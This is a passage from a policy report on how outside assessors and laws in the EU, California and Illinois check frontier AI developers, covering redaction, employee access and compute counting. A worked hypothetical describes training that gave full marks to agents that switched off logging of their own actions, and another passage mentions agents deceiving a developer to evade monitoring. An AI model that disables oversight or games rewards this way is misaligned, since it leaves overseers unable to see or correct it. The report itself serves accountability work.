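| Disputes | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly | METR can publicly challenge redactions |
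| Conflicts of interest | Has done joint research with OpenAI | Takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs; OpenAI screens staff for conflicts | No shares in Anthropic or financial dependence on it; the rest of METR can't see the team's work |

The most restrictive of these terms bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The main reason to embed assessors is that models can be dangerous before release, but the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the unreleased model it tests. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but an appeal to it stays within OpenAI's organisation.

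The terms Transluce lists also set no deadline for OpenAI's review of the draft. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a delay could make a report much less useful even if OpenAI redacts nothing. In October, METR had asked developers to commit to timely publication. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, and could add a deadline then.

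### Working on the company's premises and computers

The simplest way to protect records from leaking is to bring the assessor to them. A secure on-site arrangement could work like this:

1. The company checks the assessors' backgrounds for security risks and conflicts of interest.
2. It gives them laptops and accounts that open only the agreed records.
3. The assessors search the records and run their tests on the company's own computers.
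4. They write their report there, and the company checks it for secrets before any of it leaves the building.

When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, both researchers had an escort on site and their OpenAI laptops never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.

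These precautions make it hard to copy files, but assessors can still remember what they read. Reuters has reported that AI companies worry assessors could take what they learn to rivals. Confidentiality agreements help, as does Anthropic's rule that other METR staff can't see the embedded team's work, but assessors will still know one company's ideas when they assess the next.

Working on the company's equipment also creates risks for the assessor. The company can usually record every search made on laptops it runs, which could reveal what the assessor suspects. It could also see the assessor's test questions. Transluce will be able to run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, so it may want to save a few questions for later.

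An assessor also can't easily tell whether their account shows everything. If a search returns 40 documents, another 20 may be hidden. The assessor could watch an employee run the same search and compare the totals. This would show whether the assessor's account was restricted, but not whether the company had deleted records or never kept them.

### Company attestation of what employees say

Employees often know things that nobody wrote down. But an employee can misremember or guess, and a chance remark can reveal a trade secret. Apollo's agreement deals with this through company attestation, which works as follows:

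1. An employee tells an Apollo assessor something relevant.
2. The assessor looks for independent evidence, for example in training records. If they can establish the fact that way, they don't need the attestation.
3. If they can't, they ask OpenAI to attest to it formally.
4. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can publish the fact.
5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish it, but can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

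A company attestation proves only that the company is willing to commit itself to the claim. It is still more useful than an employee's casual remark, because the company can't later dismiss a false attestation as one engineer's confusion. A report should always distinguish facts the assessor established from facts the company attested to, since the latter still rest on the developer's word.

The procedure works badly when the fact is embarrassing. OpenAI has good reason to confirm that its engineers fixed a problem quickly, but much less reason to confirm that they ignored it for months. The request can also expose the source. If only three people knew about the problem, their managers can probably guess who mentioned it. Assessors can reduce this risk by asking about several facts at once and by looking for documents before asking for an attestation.

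### The right to describe the limits

Apollo uses the term "meta-transparency" for its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI may keep a document secret, but Apollo can tell readers that some evidence is missing and how much this matters.

Transluce says it will use a similar right to report what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with those of other assessments. If an assessor made 30 requests and the company refused four, readers could judge whether those four concerned minor details or the main question.

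This improves on the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted something. Readers of the review's summary could not tell whether it was short because there was little to report or because OpenAI had removed the rest.

The right also discourages unreasonable refusals, because the company knows the public will hear about them. But it doesn't help with records the assessor never knew to ask for.

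### One finding, from discovery to publication

Suppose a developer has accepted the terms that OpenAI and Apollo agreed on. Also suppose that in one training run in August, a faulty scoring program gave full marks to agents that had switched off logging of their own actions. This would contradict the developer's claim that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers.

The assessor has access only to the models and periods agreed on before the work begins. If these don't include the August run, the assessor will probably never hear of it.

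Suppose they do include it, and an engineer remembers the problem. She can mention it in an interview if she is on the approved list. Otherwise, if she contacts the assessor herself, the assessor has to involve the company before they can have a substantive conversation, so she may decide not to write.

Suppose she is on the list and tells the assessor, who then asks for the transcripts and scores from the run. The company could refuse by saying they would reveal valuable training methods. It has promised not to refuse just because the data is unfavourable, but the assessor couldn't tell whether that was the real reason. Here the company agrees, and the assessor reads a random sample of 400 transcripts. In 12 of them an agent switched off its logging, and all 12 got full marks.

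The engineer also said that her team had noticed the problem in August and let the run continue. The assessor finds no document that confirms this, and the company declines to attest to it, so it can't go in the report. The company then asks the assessor to remove the description of the scoring program and the number of transcripts, because both would tell competitors about its training. The public report might say:

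> Training rewarded some behaviour that would help a model avoid oversight, which contradicts the company's claim. At the company's request, we removed a description of the training task and the number of cases, so readers can't judge how common the problem was. We also asked the company to confirm an employee's statement, and it declined.

The published report kept the assessor's conclusion but omitted much of the evidence. Once the assessor had the transcripts, the company could weaken the finding only in ways that the report could mention. Earlier, it could have prevented the finding much more easily, and without leaving a trace, by agreeing only to a narrow scope or a short interview list. Negotiations over scope therefore deserve at least as much attention as the redaction rules.

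The other agreements would have produced different reports. Under Transluce's terms, the public would have learned nothing if the model was internal-only, though the board committee would have received everything. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the number of transcripts would hardly fit any of the categories the company has named for redaction. If Anthropic had insisted on removing the number anyway, METR could have objected publicly.

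### What the critics say and what the terms say

Apollo says that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, though some press coverage could leave readers thinking that OpenAI can suppress any finding it dislikes. OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes, which, as Infobae reports, could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. A separate promise covers the earlier stage, when OpenAI decides what to show Apollo. Mother Jones lists OpenAI's permitted reasons for withholding information but leaves out this promise.

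The word "simply" matters because an embarrassing finding about how a company trains its models will nearly always also contain something confidential, which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove. Apollo's terms therefore protect its conclusions much better than the evidence behind them.

Mother Jones also describes METR's access as undefined. OpenAI's announcement refers vaguely to "agreed access", but it also lists the checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records that METR can sample. The magazine's point about the scope is better supported. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. Under that proposal, assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

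The broadest criticism is that the assessors don't have the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would give assessors a record of what people said at the time, which interviews can't provide because they depend on what people remember and are willing to repeat.

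OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

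The reply makes the interview rules sound less rigid, but OpenAI still decides who can speak, and the reply doesn't address the lack of access to messages. There are good reasons not to open all of Slack, which probably contains legal advice and personal information, but OpenAI could remove privileged material and let assessors search the channels where staff discuss the training run or monitor under assessment.

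thezvi takes a balanced view. He welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, without mentioning the earlier and stronger promise.

### The October dismissals

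In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating these agreements, it fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside assessors. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

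Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so communicating with assessors was part of his job. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an assessor something useful.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees less willing to talk. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor if they can speak freely. The assessor then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If only two of the ten are on the approved list, that chance falls to 36%. If fear also cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2%, the assessor's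 chance falls to 4%, and the assessor might wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make it harder for managers to learn who said what. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, so employees who do so are following company policy. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule for topics within each assessment's scope and promise in writing not to punish anyone for following it. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only with real employee-level access, and that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

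## What the law requires to be checked and what it keeps confidential

A developer can decline to answer an assessor's question under a private agreement, but a government can demand an answer and fine the company if it is false. Because government files can leak, laws that require developers to disclose information usually also limit who may see it. They typically do this through layered disclosure, in which the regulator gets the full document and the public gets a redacted version. Sometimes an auditor also reads the full document and publishes a statement about it.

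Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that succeeds at more than 10% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. A new model succeeds at 14%. The developer adds safeguards, which lower the figure to 8%, and releases the model. In the full report, the developer gives both figures, describes the tasks and explains how the safeguards work. In the public version, it states only that the released model was within its limit. An auditor who has read both versions could confirm that statement and tell readers whether the omitted details matter.

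Readers then know that someone other than the developer has compared the two versions. The public version also shows whether the result was above or below the limit, without revealing anything about the tasks or safeguards to attackers. The method fails if the full report leaves something out, if nobody reads it, or if the developer can cut anything it wants from the public version.

### What the European Union can ask for

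The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) in the EU. Article 53 and its annexes require these companies to keep technical documentation on how they built and tested each model, including how much computation they used to train it. They don't have to publish this documentation, but they must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give businesses that build products on a model separate documents about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content.

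Developers have further duties if a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the developer must test such a model for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. Releasing it under an open licence doesn't remove these duties.

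Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had two main ways to check compliance. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation and any other information it needs. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of 60 independent scientists.

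These powers produce different kinds of evidence. A reply to a request is still the developer's own account, much like a company attestation, except that the developer risks a fine if it is false. In the hacking example, the Commission could learn about the 14% by asking for all the test results, but it would have to trust that the company had sent them all. In an evaluation, its experts could run hacking tasks themselves, but they would probably be testing the released model, so they could check the 8% more easily than the 14%.

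Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act to keep what they learn confidential. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, public security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. Deleting the data limits what could be stolen, but it also leaves less evidence for anyone who later wants to re-examine a decision.

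The clearest example of layered disclosure in the EU is the voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything from the summaries that would make their safeguards less effective, as well as "sensitive commercial information", which could cover much more than trade secrets. The Code doesn't require them to explain each removal to the public.

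### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it requested information from AI developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests without naming the companies. A later cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

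Mondaq describes one set of requests to developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 links the figure of 30 to the safety questions, which makes that inquiry look broader than it does in Mondaq's more detailed account.

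It is unclear whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, as distinct from a model, but can be fined for a misleading answer. If the same rule applied here, a company with something to hide would be safer not replying, though that might lead the Commission to investigate further.

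In October, the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48, which notes that a request doesn't in itself mean a company has broken the law. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers could be especially useful because a developer's reply covers only what the Commission asked about.

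### California's rules on redaction

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies more on publication. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text.

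A developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

In the hacking example, the company might remove the 14% and write that it withheld an early test result for cybersecurity reasons. Readers would know something was missing and could question the reason, since an old percentage would hardly help an attacker. But the company doesn't have to show anyone the full text, only keep it for five years in case there is an investigation.

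Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can't obtain these documents through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents, using only anonymised and combined information.

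The definition of an incident is narrow. The attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and deception in a test designed to provoke it would not count.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

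Whether the law applies depends on how much computation a developer used, but the developer doesn't have to publish that figure. In its annual review of the law's definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists the same main duties, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an outside audit.

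### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large AI developers to have an audit every year from 2028. The governor signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins describe the audit requirement as the first of its kind in the United States, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as part of a wider shift away from relying on developers' own reports.

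The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the process:

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act.
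3. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses its internal controls and explains what the audit examined.
5. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

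The audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and public reports, which also bans false statements and sets redaction rules much like California's. An auditor could therefore report that a developer had hidden something without a good reason. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different part of the act.

A clean audit would show mainly that the developer kept its own promises. The act requires the developer to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't set them. If the company in the hacking example had chosen a limit of 50%, it could have released the model at 14% and still passed the audit.

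The last step differs from the usual form of layered disclosure because state officials can ask for access to the report but get it with the developer's redactions. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. Ordinarily, though, only the auditor and the developer will see the full report.

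The developer also decides what to remove from the auditor's report. If the auditor objected to the removal of the 14%, the developer could try to redact the objection too. It would have to justify the redaction and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. But the act doesn't give the auditor a right to object publicly, whereas METR can do so at Anthropic.

Two other gaps could matter. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would disqualify an auditor. The act also protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to people with the relevant authority inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to the auditor. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might reasonably want that protection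 before speaking to an auditor. Illinois could close this gap by extending the protection to those reports.

### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI verifiers and auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider applicants' expertise and independence, and have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

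*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. But developers don't have to hire the organisations that carry out these assessments. The organisations must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings about any particular company. They may redact these reports on the same grounds that SB 53 allows developers to redact theirs.

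A developer might still choose to hire a designated auditor because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. The designation could also help developers in Illinois find a competent auditor, which they will need starting in the year California must finish its criteria.

### The White House Accord

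The federal government has so far relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

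Under the external-auditor clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor or evaluator is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a monitor designed to read half of all agent sessions would pass if it read half of them.

The clause doesn't specify who qualifies as independent, who pays, what records the auditor may see, how often audits happen or whether anyone outside the company learns the result. The Accord also doesn't create a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. METR's arrangement at Anthropic would probably satisfy the clause, but so might a two-week review by a consultant whose findings only the board committee reads.

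The companies agreed to meet to develop standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Until then, the Accord has no penalties of its own. A company that broke its promise could still face a claim that it had misled the public. OpenAI already faces such a claim in California.

### The rules side by side

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
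|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them | No required outside check; the attorney general can sue | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | An external auditor or evaluator |
| What they see | Documentation and answers on request; the model itself in an evaluation | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | All material reasonably necessary, without redactions | Not specified |
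| What the public gets | A summary of training content; under the Code, some summaries of safety documents | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same as in California, plus a redacted audit report | Not specified |
| Who decides on redactions | The developer, for what it publishes | The developer, with reasons | The developer, with reasons, including for the audit report | Not specified |
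| Maximum penalty for a false statement | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for false information given to the Commission | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |

The penalties differ most for the largest companies. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. In California, the maximum for one false statement is $1 million whatever the company's size. If a developer thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most $100,000. That is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, which would probably worry more about damage to its reputation.

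### Are the trade-secret exemptions too wide?

Some lawyers think California protects trade secrets too little. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, points out that developers often license confidential information from other companies under nondisclosure agreements. SB 53's redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, not what it sends to the state. State officials may also send incident reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and need only "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

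The risk seems modest, because developers send the state mainly summaries and short descriptions of incidents. They can usually write these without including another company's secrets, and the public can't request them.

The argument that the exemption is too wide rests on the term "trade secret", which SB 53 doesn't define. Under California's general law, it covers information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method clearly fits, but a company could argue that its record of failed safeguards does too, since a competitor would benefit from knowing what doesn't work. The public might need that same record to judge whether the company is careful.

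SB 53 allows only necessary redactions, which should rule out many poorly justified ones. But the developer decides what is necessary, and can keep its explanation vague if a clearer one would reveal what was redacted. California's attorney general could challenge a redaction in court, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

A narrower definition could expose genuine secrets, and the developer would still be the one applying it. It would be better to keep the present grounds for redaction and let someone who has read the full text overrule the developer. Neither California nor Illinois provides for this outside court. The Code of Practice allows broader removals, but the AI Office receives the full documents and can at least notice when a public summary is misleading.

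### Does the regulator become a target?

An office that held the full safety files of every leading developer would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services, because the files would describe weaknesses in several companies' defences. Governments have had sensitive records stolen before. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

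Journalists, competitors and campaigners could also ask for the files under laws on access to government records. California exempted such reports because its legislature worried that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Illinois also exempts full audit reports and auditors' working papers if the state receives them. In the EU, anyone can request documents from the Commission, but it can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them.

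These exemptions don't protect against hacking. California requires its emergency office to limit access to reports on internal use to staff who need them and to guard against unauthorised access, but how well this works depends on the state's security.

The developer's own systems are already a target and contain far more than a regulator would need. Test results, dates and records of decisions are enough to check many claims, and are much less dangerous than model weights or instructions for an attack. Keeping sensitive files from officials prevents theft from the regulator, but it also makes deception easier, because a regulator that sees only the public version is poorly placed to notice a misleading redaction.

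If developers had to copy model weights into the Commission's planned test environments, thieves would have a second place to steal the weights from. If experts instead used the models through an interface on the developers' own servers, the weights could stay there, but the developers might be able to see the tests.

Officials could also read sensitive files at the developer's offices without taking copies, a condition Illinois lets developers impose on auditors. The developer would then hold the only full copies and could alter them before a later investigation. To detect any changes, the regulator could keep a cryptographic commitment to the files, which would be almost useless to a thief. The commitment wouldn't show that the original files were true. California and Illinois already require developers to keep the full text of redacted documents, so this step would add very little work.

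## Measuring compute use and reporting it without exposing details

The EU sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California sets one of 10^26, so someone has to count the computation to determine which rules apply. A developer or assessor can estimate the total for a training run from the model and its training data, or from the chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The two methods rely on different records, so an assessor can use one to check the other.

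### Counting from the model

A model's size is its number of parameters, which are mostly the weights that training adjusts. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. This gives:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

An invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need:

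6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some computation, such as the extra needed for long texts, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is about the size of the invented model. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

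The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its total would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. An assessor who knew only the total parameter count would overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

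### Counting from the chips

The other formula is:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work uses. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, so language model training typically achieves 20 to 60%, according to Erben and colleagues.

Suppose the developer trained the invented model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation, the chips together would perform about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and take about 64 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

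A chip's peak speed is roughly twice as high with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, so an assessor who used the 16-bit figure for an 8-bit run would get about half the true total. The European Commission counts operations in all number formats equally.

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use the chip method, partly because it reveals less. An assessor needs the number of chips, the dates and the average utilisation, while the other method requires details of the model's design and the size of its training data, which developers guard more closely.

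### When the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. With good records, the gap should be much smaller.

Suppose the developer claims 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the records show that the chips ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation. That comes to 5.0 × 10^25, or 40% more than the claim. Possible explanations include:

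- The chips repeated some calculations instead of storing the results, which saves memory. In the extreme case this adds two operations per parameter for each token, and raises the total to 4.8 × 10^25.
- Part of the run failed and staff repeated it.
- The developer trained the model on more data than it stated.
- The chips also did other work.

The first explanation is innocent and would account for most of the gap, but the third would make the claim false. The assessor can't determine from the totals alone which explanation applies, but knows which records to ask for next.

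Agreement between the methods can also be misleading. Developers often calculate utilisation by measuring how many tokens the model processes per second, multiplying by six times the number of parameters, and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If an assessor puts this figure into the chip formula, the peak speed cancels out and the answer is always 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two estimates would match even if the developer had lied about the number of parameters.

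For an independent check, the assessor must either use utilisation measured by the chips' own counters or allow for the whole plausible range. If utilisation was between 20 and 60%, the 64-day run used between 1.8 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This range is too wide to confirm 3.6 × 10^25, but it shows that the run used more than 10^25 and less than 10^26 FLOP, which may be enough for a legal threshold.

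### What counts as training

Two honest people with perfect records can still get very different compute totals if they disagree about what to include. The European Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, for training data that anyone can access, and for research that helped only by teaching its staff something.

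In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting much more, including everything the developer spent on the way to the final system except work that only reduces risks to society and openly available resources that others paid for. They are especially concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training the model that DeepSeek partly distilled it from.

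The table applies three definitions to the invented model, with invented figures for the other work.

| Work | FLOP | Final run only | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 3.6 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | 0.4 × 10^25 | No | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10^25 | No | Counts | Counts |
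| Earlier run, abandoned | 0.6 × 10^25 | No | No | Counts |
| Training the teacher model | 5.0 × 10^25 | No | No | Counts |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.1 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| **Total** | | **3.6 × 10^25** | **4.8 × 10^25** | **10.4 × 10^25** |

The largest total is nearly three times the smallest and the only one above 10^26. The teacher model accounts for most of the difference. Casper and colleagues welcomed the European Commission's draft guidelines for counting the compute used to train teacher models, but the final version lets developers leave it out.

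Whether to count the abandoned run is less clear. Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded experiments because they add to general knowledge rather than to one model's abilities. Casper and colleagues reply that such exclusions let developers hide large parts of a project. But if staff restarted a failed run from a saved copy, the compute used before that copy was saved shaped the final weights and should count under either approach.

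The compute used for reinforcement learning is easy to undercount because the model has to generate many attempts before the developer can train it on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it is trained on, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter and training takes about six. A developer that counted only the training would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute. OpenAI's agreement with METR covers its "largest" reinforcement learning run, and which run is largest could depend on whether generation is counted.

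The rules are least clear about inference during research, such as when AI agents write code and run experiments for the company. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, which made more sense when people did nearly all the research. An agent that designs a better training method and applies it itself doesn't fit that description, so a strict reader might count the compute it uses.

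The European Commission allows developers to use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions. A developer that reports 3.6 × 10^25 could therefore have used between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25. This hardly matters so far above the 10^25 threshold, but a developer that reports 0.9 × 10^25 could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. An assessor should examine reports between about 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 much more closely than others. The margin covers measurement errors and doesn't allow developers to leave out work the rules include.

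A broad definition also helps keep details secret. An assessor can confirm the total for all jobs mostly from how many chips ran and for how long, but would have to know what each job was for to confirm that a developer excluded only what it was allowed to. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques for a similar reason, since chip records can't separate two jobs that run on the same chip at once. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that explain each exclusion and estimate. A developer could give the items to an assessor in confidence and publish the total with the definition used to calculate it.

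### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Compute use is harder to measure when it has to be broken down by purpose. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this effort over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the promised computing power. According to Quartz's summary of the article, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. By the time the article was published, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

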